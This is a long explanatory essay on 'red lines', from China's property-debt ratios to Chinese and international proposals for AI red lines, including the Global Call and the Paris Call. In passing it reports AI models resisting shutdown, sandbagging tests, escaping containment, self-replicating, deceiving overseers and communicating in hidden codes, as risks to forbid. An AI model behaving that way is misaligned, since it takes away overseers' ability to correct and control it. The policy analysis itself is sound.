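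To illustrate the ratios, suppose a developer has assets of 200 billion yuan, including 20 billion in cash. Its liabilities total 158 billion: 50 billion in advance payments from home buyers, 70 billion in loans and bonds, and 38 billion in bills from builders and other suppliers. It must repay 25 billion of the loans and bonds this year. Its equity, which is assets minus liabilities, is 42 billion.

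The company fails all three tests, so it decides to sell an office building with a book value of 10 billion and use the money to repay loans due this year. The table shows how the ratios change if the building sells at full value or at a 20 per cent discount. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| | Before the sale | Building sold for 10 | Building sold for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liabilities ÷ assets, both without buyers' advances | 108 ÷ 150 = 72% (fails) | 98 ÷ 140 = 70% (passes) | 100 ÷ 140 = 71% (fails) |
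| Net debt ÷ equity | 50 ÷ 42 = 119% (fails) | 40 ÷ 42 = 95% (passes) | 42 ÷ 40 = 105% (fails) |
| Cash ÷ debt due within a year | 20 ÷ 25 = 80% (fails) | 20 ÷ 15 = 133% (passes) | 20 ÷ 17 = 118% (passes) |
| Lines crossed | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| New debt allowed over a year | 0 | 9 | 3.1 |

At full price, one sale moves the company from the worst category to the best. It may then borrow another 9 billion, which would bring its debt back to 69 billion, almost where it started. At the lower price, the sale reduces its equity by 2 billion and leaves it in breach of two red lines. This difference mattered a great deal once many developers were trying to sell buildings at the same time.

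The company could also have improved its score without selling anything, by holding back 5 billion yuan that it was about to pay its builders. It would then have had 25 billion in cash, exactly enough to pass the third test. With two lines crossed instead of three, it could have borrowed another 3.5 billion. It would have been no safer, because it would still have owed the builders their money. The first ratio would have worsened slightly, from 72 to 73 per cent, but a developer already over that line faced no extra restriction for going further over it.

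### Defaults, and a policy that faded away

From mid-2021 many developers defaulted on their debts, in a market that at its peak had accounted for a quarter of the Chinese economy, according to Reuters (2026). Evergrande, one of the most indebted, ran short of cash that year. The Standard's *China dropping red lines policy that sent property sector into crisis* blames the red lines, which it says "backfired spectacularly" by cutting off the sector's cash. The Wire China also treats them as the trigger because they forced overstretched companies to restructure or fail.

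The red lines were probably the trigger, given the timing, but they don't explain why the damage was so great. Developers had come to depend on selling flats before building them, and Caixin's *China Raises Threshold for New-Home Presales Under New National Standard* (2026) names that funding model as a contributor to the crisis. A company that needs new deposits to finish earlier projects is in trouble whenever sales slow, even without a cap on its loans. The red lines made it much harder to borrow through a slump. It is hard to say whether a slower tightening would have avoided the crash or only postponed it.

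Regulators loosened the policy in stages. From December 2021 they excluded loans for mergers and acquisitions from the calculation so that healthier developers could buy projects from failing ones. In early 2023 they began to soften their approach more generally. People familiar with the matter said in a story carried by The Edge Singapore that at least three developers stopped submitting the figures around then, and that others stopped in early 2025.

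The public learned of this only in January 2026, when Chinese media reported that developers no longer had to file the ratios every month. A newspaper run by the housing ministry said the policy had basically ended, according to The Star's *China reportedly drops rules that sparked property crisis, developer shares surge* (2026). Shares in China Aoyuan, a developer, rose by a third.

The three red lines are no longer in use for most companies, but regulators still watch some of the same ratios at the weakest ones. According to GMT8 Press' *Multiple real estate companies* (2026), some high-risk developers still have to report figures such as their ratio of liabilities to assets to a special team in the city where they have their headquarters. Banks also had little appetite for risk and still kept tight control over new loans, according to an analyst quoted in MNI's *China's Property Market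 To Continue Decline Over 2026*.

Regulators have since turned to rules that apply to individual buildings. On 28 August 2026, the day legislators passed the farmland law, three government bodies ordered developers to finish the main structure of a residential building before selling flats in it. Under the old ratios, a developer could look sound as a company even if one of its towers stood half built and the buyers had already paid. A wider package of property measures issued that evening also makes it harder to move money between projects. 9fin, a financial data company, expects the surviving developers to face slower turnover and bigger funding gaps as a result.

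## How Chinese officials and scholars use 红线 for AI

Chinese officials mostly speak of red lines for AI as something the state still has to draw. When they write about the most serious dangers, they tend to use 底线 or 失控 (*shīkòng*, "loss of control") instead. Chinese scholars use "red line" more freely and usually mean a ban. But their best-known proposals are in English, so they are weak evidence of how 红线 is used in Chinese.

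### Officials who ask for red lines

On 9 November 2025, at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Vice-Minister of Justice Li Mingzheng said that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines" for AI, according to *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth* (Jiang, 2025). "High line" presumably translates 高线, a standard to aspire to. If so, Li wanted the law to forbid some conduct and encourage better conduct. He did not name an act that would cross a red line.

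Yang Jianwen, deputy director of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, also spoke at the forum and listed gaps in data security, biased algorithms and deepfakes as risks. Beijing's chief prosecutor, Zhu Yapin, described cases in which people had deleted AI companies' training data or stolen data from their cloud servers, and said the city had brought its first criminal case over copyright infringement with a generative model. Zhu's examples were all crimes committed by people, whom a court can punish. The red lines that scientists propose also cover what an AI system might do by itself, such as copying itself to other computers, but neither Yang's list nor Zhu's examples included anything of that kind.

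Speakers at the Boao Forum in March 2025, some months before the Wuzhen meeting, were worried about jobs. The first sentence of Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'* attributes the call to government advisers in general, but the person who suggested clear red lines for AI applications was Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary general of the State Council, made a looser request for "careful scrutiny" of applications that replace human workers without improving the service or helping the environment. She said the market could not settle the question alone: "When [technology] causes extreme harm to people, the government must step in."

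A hospital that bought software to read scans more accurately than its staff do would probably satisfy Jiang Xiaojuan, even if it then needed fewer radiologists. A call centre that replaced its staff with a chatbot whose answers were equally good would not, and an official would have to decide whether the saving justified the lost jobs. Such a decision is closer to Shanghai's procedure for a water main on protected land than to a flat ban.

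### 红线, 底线 or neither

Xi Jinping's fullest recent remarks on AI use the term 底线 ("bottom line") but not 红线. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to 筑牢安全底线, literally "build the safety bottom line solid". The official English version has "strengthen the line of security", which does not show that the original used 底线. Later in the speech, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures for 防范失控 ("guarding against loss of control").

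底线 suits Xi's request because he named a condition to preserve, human control over AI, and left others to decide how to preserve it. His speech did not forbid any specific act, so it gives regulators no prohibition to enforce.

In September 2025, TC260, a standards committee under the CAC, published the more detailed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as guidance for regulators and companies. Its main passages on loss of control, which Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) prints in Chinese and English, contain neither 红线 nor 底线. TC260 added a principle headed 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, guarding against loss of control") and wrote that AI must remain 始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control"). Xi used the same wording in Shanghai ten months later, so it is probably becoming the set official phrase.

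Li Qiang, the legal scholar who wrote the Tsinghua entry, found no established Chinese definition of 失控 ("loss of control") for AI. He proposed that control has failed when a system does not pursue the goals people intended, or when people can no longer supervise it and intervene effectively. He also suggested borrowing two tests from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it helps plan the group's operations as well as paying for them, but "effective control" requires proof that it ordered the particular act. By analogy, a company that gives an AI agent a goal and a budget, and lets it choose its own steps, might have overall control without effective control. The two tests would therefore set very different limits for a red line against "loss of control".

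Wang Yingchun, a commentator from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, brought the phrase "bottom line" (底线) into the discussion of Framework 2.0 and applied it to both political order and human extinction. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), Wang wrote on the CAC's website that the aim was to guard the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

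TC260 itself uses a scale. Regulators are to grade each risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five grades, from "low" to "extremely serious". A regulator can demand more safeguards as the risk grows, but the grades don't set a point at which a developer must stop. TC260 comes closest to setting one when it recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

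China's AI ethics rules also work without either word, as far as an English translation can show. Eleven government and scientific bodies published MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025) as a draft in August 2025, with the industry ministry (MIIT) first among them, and the final trial version followed in April 2026. Neither "red line" nor "bottom line" occurs in the draft's articles on principles, committees and review. (Xi's translator dropped a 底线, so another translator could have done the same.)

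Under the draft, a laboratory whose AI project might endanger health, dignity or public order applies to an ethics committee, usually its own. The ordinary procedure runs as follows:

1. The project leader submits the plan, the data sources, the intended users and an assessment of how people might misuse the result.
2. At least five committee members meet. They ask, among other things, whether users can intervene in the system and whether the risks are reasonable relative to the benefits.
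3. Within 30 days the committee approves the project, sends it back for changes or refuses it.
4. If the project is on a national list of sensitive activities, outside experts must review it again before the committee decides.
5. The committee checks an approved project at least once a year, or every six months if it is on the list, and may suspend or end it.

The industry and science ministries write the list and adjust it as needed. Minor changes to an approved project get a simplified review by two members, and emergencies get a decision within 72 hours. This looks much like how China manages an ecological protection red line, with an office that decides, a list, and a way to change the list. It may be an emerging administrative red line in Chinese AI policy, although its drafters seem not to have called it one.

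### The seven bottom lines of 2013

Chinese internet users had lived with official lines for more than a decade before anyone proposed one for AI. In August 2013 Lu Wei, who ran the State Internet Information Office, met celebrities with large followings on Weibo, a microblogging site, and obtained their agreement to "seven bottom lines" (七条底线). Users were to respect:

- laws and regulations
- the socialist system
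- the national interest
- citizens' lawful rights and interests
- social order
- moral norms
- factual accuracy

Police began a campaign against online rumours the same month and arrested several well-known bloggers. In November, Beijing Youth Daily reported that the authorities had "handled" at least 100,000 Weibo accounts under the policy. Rules issued in 2014 required messaging companies to include the seven lines in the terms of service that every user had to accept.

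Users could not tell from the phrase "the national interest" which posts would go too far. Censors decided case by case, so cautious users avoided posting anything that might come near the line. A mapped boundary has nearly the opposite effect, because a farmer who knows where it runs can build right up to it.

Lu's slogan uses 底线, not 红线, but Chinese writers often use the two words interchangeably. A Chinese reader who sees 红线 in a sentence about chatbots may well think first of what a chatbot must not say about politics. This is an inference from usage, and a survey of Chinese readers could easily show that it is wrong.

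The practice behind the slogan has carried over to AI. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The government issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Developers must guard against 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first, according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. A company cannot lawfully launch a model in China until it has registered the model with the CAC and met the CAC's standards.

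One of the standard's main drafting bodies helped write a set of sample questions that give an idea of what counts as a violation. Some test whether the model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. The set puts questions about Taiwan's democratization under "undermining national unity".

### Does "AI safety" mean political security?

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so 人工智能安全 can refer to preventing a model from helping a terrorist, leaking data or criticizing the Communist Party. Xi used the word broadly in his Shanghai speech. Just after asking for human control of AI, he objected to countries that put their own 安全 above that of others.

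Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that political security comes first, and that Western researchers who see China converging on their own concerns are reading too much into a shared phrase. His main example is a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, signed in December 2024. Western analysts took it to show agreement about catastrophic risks. Colville points out that ten of the 17 also helped write the standard that lists the 31 risks, so he expects them to use "safety" in roughly the same sense as the standard.

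He also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models praised the government's efforts but named no programme, while Alibaba's named some but steered him towards official ones. When he asked about democratization in Taiwan, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed. The test covered only three chatbots and a few questions, but the answers fit the standard closely.

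Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took a similar view of a draft companion standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. They explain in a note that "safety" in the draft covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of content that criticizes Party rule.

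The evidence on the other side comes mostly from Framework 2.0, in which TC260 warned that models learn the basics of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from their training data and that terrorists could exploit this. It also wrote that AI might one day make a sudden leap in intelligence, copy itself, seek power and compete with humanity for control. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, considered the attention to such extreme risks one of the most important changes from the 2024 version.

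TC260 has since gone further in Framework 3.0, published in September 2026. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), TC260 described AI that increasingly improves itself and called for vigilance in case this outruns human control. It also discussed industry reports of models that resist shutdown, deliberately do badly on tests or break out of containment. MIRI, an American AI safety institute, compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the memo leaves out less encouraging statements. Even so, the discussion of shutdown resistance suggests that TC260 is concerned with more than political content.

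The two camps disagree less than they appear to, because they mostly look at different documents. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, argue that severe risks now matter to Chinese policymakers. They also accept that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules, and they stress that Framework 2.0 is not binding. Chinese law has required developers to control content, while the warnings about weapons and runaway AI have been advisory.

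That could change quickly. Four months after the first framework appeared in 2024, TC260 published a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some were in force within the next nine months. The finished standards that Sheehan and Singer mention cover labels on AI-generated content, which is again about information. But TC260 also wants developers to keep sensitive material on weapons out of training data, which they already filter for political reasons. The clearest sign of change would be a rule that a model must pass a test for dangerous weapons knowledge before launch, as it must now for political answers.

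### What scholars propose

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, writing in Chinese, use 红线 for AI in its strictest sense. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, Yao Xu and his colleagues (2026) recommend 不可逾越的红线 ("uncrossable red lines") wherever human survival or strategic stability is at stake, and flexible rules for innovation and the economy. They want red lines for loss of control over highly autonomous systems, misjudgement by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids, financial systems or satellites. They leave job losses and privacy to each country, whereas Jiang Xiaojuan thought jobs were the area where the government might have to step in.

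Yao discusses these red lines under the heading 底线治理 ("bottom-line governance"), so the two terms overlap here too. His red lines resemble arms control more than land-use planning. He expects the international community to define them, and he wants investigators to be able to trace an attack and assign liability, so that the prospect of blame deters people. He also recommends "reciprocal" restraints, which each country would accept because the others did.

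Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has tried to work out which red lines would prevent human extinction. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, describe a catastrophe in three stages: something triggers a fault, the AI system begins to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens everyone. People can therefore block the trigger, react quickly to the fault or slow the spread. From this they derive four red lines:

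1. AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight.
2. AI must not help anyone to act against masses of people without their consent, for example through mass surveillance or manipulation.
3. AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure such as power, transport or finance unless human operators authorize it.
4. AI must not independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity, such as weapons of mass destruction.

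In one of their examples, a person gains control of every self-driving car. The second red line would require the AI to refuse that person's order. If it obeyed anyway, the first would ensure that operators could see what was happening and intervene, and the third would keep the AI from rewriting the traffic system's rules to spread the damage. The four lines are layered and meant to hold even when an AI system's own values have failed.

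Zeng and colleagues also admit that nobody has defined the "critical decisions" that humans must keep, or the technologies that count as non-beneficial. An AI system could influence millions of people through social media without breaking any rule of the internet. The second red line would allow mass actions with "societal approval", which a government that runs mass surveillance would surely claim to have. The fourth would allow risky research under strict human oversight if it were crucial for further AI development, and most AI companies could argue that most of their work is. Zeng and colleagues call the five red lines that IDAIS scientists agreed in Beijing "somewhat ad hoc" and fit them into their own scheme. They describe their own red lines as "by no means static" and expect people to reinterpret them as the technology changes. Because these red lines allow exceptions and revision,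 they are more like Chinese administrative red lines than a reader would expect from the word "must", though no office manages them.

Zeng considers red lines only the defensive half of the task, because they start from distrust. In his lecture slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he argues for moving from preventing risk to "optimizing symbiosis", with people and AI living as partners. He draws on the Confucian idea of harmony and on Wang Yangming, a Ming-dynasty philosopher who held that people are born with a knowledge of good and evil. He wants researchers to build AI with a sense of self, then empathy, then a morality of its own. He thinks human values will have to change too, and he adds a red line for humans, who must not give up meaningful control.

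Partnership requires trust, and so far there is little basis for it. Zeng's group has built robots that recognize themselves in a mirror and shown what he calls "very initial" altruistic behaviour, but that is far from a superintelligence anyone could rely on. He seems to know this. According to MIRI, he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Presumably he would keep the red lines for a long time.

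Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise working on AI safety, made a more practical proposal to ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. He defined red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". Countries would first agree on the red lines, starting from the Beijing scientists' list and the dangers in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which China had signed. A network of testers in every major centre of AI development would then watch for early signs that a model was approaching a red line. Crossing a threshold would trigger agreed responses, such as more safety research and closer human oversight until the developer had proved the model safe.

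Tse thus distinguished the red line from the threshold. If the red line is an AI system copying itself beyond human control, for example, testers cannot wait for that to happen, so they might set the threshold at a model that completes most of the steps of copying itself in a sealed test environment. Tse told the ministers that one government-affiliated think tank and two state-funded laboratories in China were already testing models for threats such as cyberattacks. He added that academic groups were studying autonomy and the misuse of chemistry and biology.

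Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, where the Communist Party trains its senior officials, combines a fixed limit with movable ones in what he calls a 安全底线设计 ("safety bottom-line design"). In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025) wants to prevent an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl disaster. He argues that ordinary risk management looks only at how a danger develops and what harm it does. He would first ask what kind of system is causing the danger, and would finish by asking how the harm will affect later generations.

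The movable part is the safety threshold, the point beyond which people could no longer control a particular system. Weng thinks a fixed threshold would either hold the technology back or stop protecting anyone once conditions changed. He proposes a "breathing" boundary that developers would recalibrate based on the system's internal state, its surroundings and its past accidents. They would have to explain each change to outside reviewers, show users the current safety level and compensate them if that level fell.

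Weng wants a 不可逾越的底线 ("uncrossable bottom line") for the worst case, using the same adjective that Yao attaches to 红线. To enforce it, he would have engineers fit critical systems with a physical cut-off that no algorithm could override. If one region detected an extreme danger, regulators could freeze the same functions in similar systems worldwide. Developers would bear lifelong responsibility. He would also put any model that can write code by itself in a high-risk class with monthly audits. Nearly every leading model can now do that, so the class would cover most of the industry, which seems to support his point about fixed limits.

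### Who sets each line, and whether anyone can measure it

| Example | Word | Who would set the line | What it covers | Can it be measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Mingzheng at Wuzhen | "Red lines", in an English report | Lawmakers and ministries | Unlawful conduct with AI | Not until someone writes the law |
| Jiang Xiaojuan at Boao | Neither, in her quoted remarks | The government | AI that only replaces workers, or does extreme harm | Job losses can; "extreme harm" is a judgement |
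| Xi in Shanghai | 底线 | Governments | Misuse and loss of human control | No |
| Framework 2.0 | Neither, in the passages on loss of control | TC260 and sector regulators | Nearly thirty risks | Roughly, on a five-grade scale |
| AI ethics measures (draft) | Neither, in English | Ethics committees, with a ministry list | Research and development | No; reviewers weigh each case |
| Seven bottom lines | 底线 | The internet regulator | Online speech | No; censors decide |
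| Generative AI standard | A list of 31 risks | Standards bodies and the CAC | Mainly what a model may say | Yes, with at least 2,000 questions |
| Yao | 红线 and 底线 | The international community | Loss of control, weapons, attacks on infrastructure | Not yet |
| Zeng and colleagues | "Redlines", in English | Researchers, as a proposal | Four kinds of AI conduct | Not until someone defines the key terms |
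| Concordia AI | "Red lines", in English | The international community | Intolerable risks | Indirectly, through tests and thresholds |
| Weng | 底线 | Developers and regulators | Worst-case loss of control | The thresholds could be; the bottom line has no number |

When 红线 appears in a Chinese text about AI, as it does in Yao's, it means a ban. Chinese planners have also used the word for maps and national quotas, but none of these lines for AI is either. Where officials have set up AI procedures like those for farmland or forests, they have used other words.

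Developers have to test every public chatbot against the 31 risks in the generative AI standard, which lists political content first. Part of the reason is surely that the Party cares most about political content, but it is also much easier to test for than loss of control. An examiner can mark an answer about Taiwan in a few seconds, but nobody has yet written 2,000 questions that would show whether a model is about to escape human control.

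## AI red lines as bans on uses and behaviours

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, defines AI red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

A water main in Shanghai can be approved across protected land if it is necessary, but AI bans of this kind make no exception for necessity. Suppose a laboratory could finish a vaccine months sooner by letting an AI agent copy itself onto every computer it could reach. An ethics committee of the sort China's draft rules describe would weigh the lives saved against the risk. A red line against self-replication would prohibit the copying outright, so the committee would have no decision to make.

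The usual reason for not letting developers justify a banned use or behaviour by its benefits is that some harms cannot be undone. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and even prison cannot deter behaviour that ends in an irreversible loss of human control, presumably because nobody would be able to impose them. The post also warns that competition rewards speed over safety. A developer under that pressure would usually find some benefit to cite if the rules allowed it.

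A ban's definition can still allow exceptions. One of the Call's sample bans covers systems that can replicate "without explicit human authorization", so the vaccine laboratory could comply by authorizing the copying. The Call does not specify who may give this authorization, and if developers may, they can exempt their own systems from the ban.

### Russell's case for a list of forbidden acts

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters at a finance forum in Hong Kong in January 2025 that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways "that you can't easily write down what ..." (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*). An inspector can check a lift for each of the limited number of ways it can fail, but nobody has a list of all the ways a system that writes software, answers medical questions and sends emails can fail.

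But people can list some things the system must never do. Russell's examples were copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on how to build biological weapons. He thought a government could reasonably require a developer to show, before release, that its system would not do these things. He credited these red lines to the dialogues he and other researchers from China and the West had been running, which also produced the Beijing statement.

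A system that passed every test on such a list could still be dangerous in ways nobody had listed. Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council acknowledge this in *AI red lines*, which the Forum published in March 2025. They add that a good red line should be hard to comply with. A developer that could comply by adding a filter to the system's output would learn nothing about how the system works, whereas one that had to give a high-confidence guarantee would have to design the system so that a guarantee was possible. Russell's proposed bans are therefore partly a way to change how engineers build AI.

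The OECD post says that the makers of current language models probably cannot prove compliance. They often can't explain why a model produced a given output, and a model trained to imitate people may pick up human habits such as self-preservation. Attackers also search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, so a low average error rate is weak evidence that a model will comply.

Taken literally, the rule would keep most leading models off the market. The post accepts this and compares AI to nuclear power, where the regulator bases the required level of safety on what the public needs, even if nobody yet knows how to build a plant that meets it. The principle is fair, but it would be much harder to apply to products that people already use every day than to a reactor nobody has built. Nuclear regulators also require an extremely low probability of failure, not zero. Even if a ban on an act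 is absolute, proof that an AI system will obey it is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose what probability of violation is acceptable.

As the OECD post points out, China's content rules for generative AI already have roughly this form, although they require test results from developers rather than a proof. A Chinese regulator would probably find Russell's burden of proof familiar, even if they disagreed with his list.

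### Three properties and nine candidates

Russell and his co-authors want a red line to have three properties:

- **Clarity:** the rule defines the forbidden behaviour well enough for someone to measure it.
- **Obvious unacceptability:** a violation does severe harm, and people would plainly regard it as wrong.
- **Universality:** the rule applies in the same way across contexts, places and times.

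Most Chinese administrative red lines would fail this test. The farmland figure of 1.8 billion mu is clear, but few people would be horrified if China had 1.79 billion. An ecological protection red line, by design, applies only on one side of a boundary.

The council members also tested nine candidate red lines for AI against the properties. These would prohibit AI systems from replicating themselves, breaking into computers, advising on weapons of mass destruction, physically attacking people, posing as human, defaming real people, spying without authorization, passing on private information or discriminating. The members stress that they do not advocate putting all nine into law, and they concede that several fall short. Defamation has grey areas, and countries define it differently. Countries also differ in which groups their discrimination laws protect.

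Weapons advice could lead to the worst harm of the nine red lines, but the authors find it hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and knowledge. A paragraph on growing bacteria may be routine for a biology student but give a terrorist a missing step. For the ban on physical attacks, the authors allow a possible exception for authorized military systems that comply with the laws of war, which fits poorly with the idea that red lines should be universal.

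### What people do with AI and what AI does by itself

The World Economic Forum article separates unacceptable uses from unacceptable behaviours. The same subject can fall under either category, as two subjects in the OECD post show.

Surveillance can fall under a ban on uses or a ban on behaviours. If a city's police use AI to track everyone who crosses a public square, they break a ban on a use, and the software is working as they intended. But a householder might make a legitimate request for an AI agent to keep the house secure, and the agent might start recording the neighbours' movements. A ban on this behaviour requires the developer to build an agent that will not do it, even if the householder later orders it to.

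Impersonation can also break either kind of ban. A fraudster who uses an AI system to imitate someone's voice breaks a ban on a use, while a chatbot that tells a user it is a real person, without being instructed to lie, breaks a ban on a behaviour.

Bans on uses and bans on behaviours have to be enforced differently. A court can punish a person who uses AI for fraud, and the prospect of punishment may deter others. Punishment cannot deter a chatbot, so a behavioural ban has to be enforced through the developer, mostly before release. The World Economic Forum article suggests licences, certification and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular purpose. It also recommends monitoring and automatic shutdown in case the argument is wrong.

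### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The campaign began on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the United Nations General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run it. In a short text, they warn that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, and that some systems have already behaved deceptively. They ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

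More than 200 prominent people and 50 organizations signed at the launch, and the campaign now counts over 300 people and 90 organizations. They include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories work for the companies that the bans would restrain, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

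The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Xue Lan, who had called at Boao six months earlier for clear red lines. Zeng Yi also signed, and wrote that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting", Wang Yangming's best-known doctrine. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, signed as organizations. The text they signed was in English, and none of them signed for the Chinese government.

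The organizers give ten examples of possible red lines, which they divide into uses and behaviours:

| Subject | Grouped as | What the ban would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Use | Giving AI launch authority or critical command decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Deploying or using weapons that kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Surveillance | Use | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
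| Impersonation | Use | Deploying systems that pass as human without disclosing that they are AI |
| Children | Use | Generating sexual abuse material, or hidden or manipulative contact with minors |
| Persuasion | Use | Manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Releasing, without control, agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
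| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that help people develop them |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Developing or deploying systems able to copy or significantly improve themselves without authorization |
| Termination | Behaviour | Developing systems that people could not shut down at once after losing control of them |

The last four are not quite behavioural bans in Russell's sense. He wants to prohibit a system from copying itself, but the Call, as worded, forbids a company to build one that *could* do so without authorization. A model that could copy itself but never did would comply with Russell's ban and might violate the Call's. A model that can write software and manage servers already has many of the skills needed to copy itself, so a ban on the ability would cover far more systems than a ban on the act.

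### A call for lines without the lines

Critics can fairly object that the campaign asks governments to agree on red lines without naming any, since its ten examples are only illustrations. The organizers say they deliberately endorse no specific lines because scientists and diplomats have to work out the definitions together. They want experts in each field to draft proposals, and they cite a March 2026 report in which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways to misuse AI in its area.

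The reply explains well why so many people signed. A campaigner against autonomous weapons and an engineer worried about runaway AI could both support the text without agreeing on which danger matters more. The reply is less convincing as a plan for reaching agreement in 15 months, because the text attracted signatures by being vague, and nearly all the negotiating was still to be done.

China's leaders also announced an ecological red line before most of it had been mapped, but they could order provincial governments to draw it. No one had the authority to meet the Call's deadline, so its organizers could only suggest steps: a brief from the UN's new scientific panel, initial endorsements at the February 2026 summit in India, a global consultation ending in Geneva in July, and then a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement to open treaty negotiations.

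They did hold workshops, six of them in five countries within six months. According to the organizers, the same six areas came up independently every time:

1. help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. loss of control over AI systems
3. offensive cyber capabilities
4. lethal autonomous weapons
5. mass manipulation
6. children's safety

"Independently" is an overstatement, since the organizers ran the campaign and many participants must have known its examples. The organizers list officials from places such as the EU, Britain, Brazil, India and Japan. China's government is not on the list, although the organizers mention company researchers from "the East".

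Naming an area of risk also falls far short of setting a red line. At the London workshop in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed specific bans, such as bans on models that update their own weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) while running, or that communicate with each other in hidden codes. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that these ideas had notable support but not full consensus. It also lists seven areas, one of which, human rights and justice, is not among the campaign's six.

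The London participants broadly agreed that governments should build red lines into procurement, finance and existing regulations instead of waiting for an ambitious treaty. They considered cooperation between the United States and China a precondition for any universal line on loss of control. Some also doubted that UN talks on autonomous weapons could succeed with so many non-democratic states taking part, though a universal line would seem to require those states.

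### Where governments stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, governments have not reached the agreement the Call asked for. The last big meeting on The Future Society's calendar is the G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December, and the host's opposition makes a breakthrough there very unlikely. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The campaign had counted his vice-president, JD Vance, among the leaders supporting binding international guardrails.

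Other governments and officials took positions closer to the campaign's that month. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

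The most detailed text was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as the first signatories. By the next day, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had also signed. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

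The Paris Call covers several of the campaign's subjects, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. But its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), never uses the phrase "red line". Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This second promise is close to the termination ban in the Global Call, but the text does not state when a company must shut a model down.

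In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and reports CeSIA's complaint that the declaration is too weak. The complaint is fair, but the signatories' promises could help prepare for red lines. They agreed to develop common evaluation methods and to warn each other of serious incidents, and any verifiable ban would need both.

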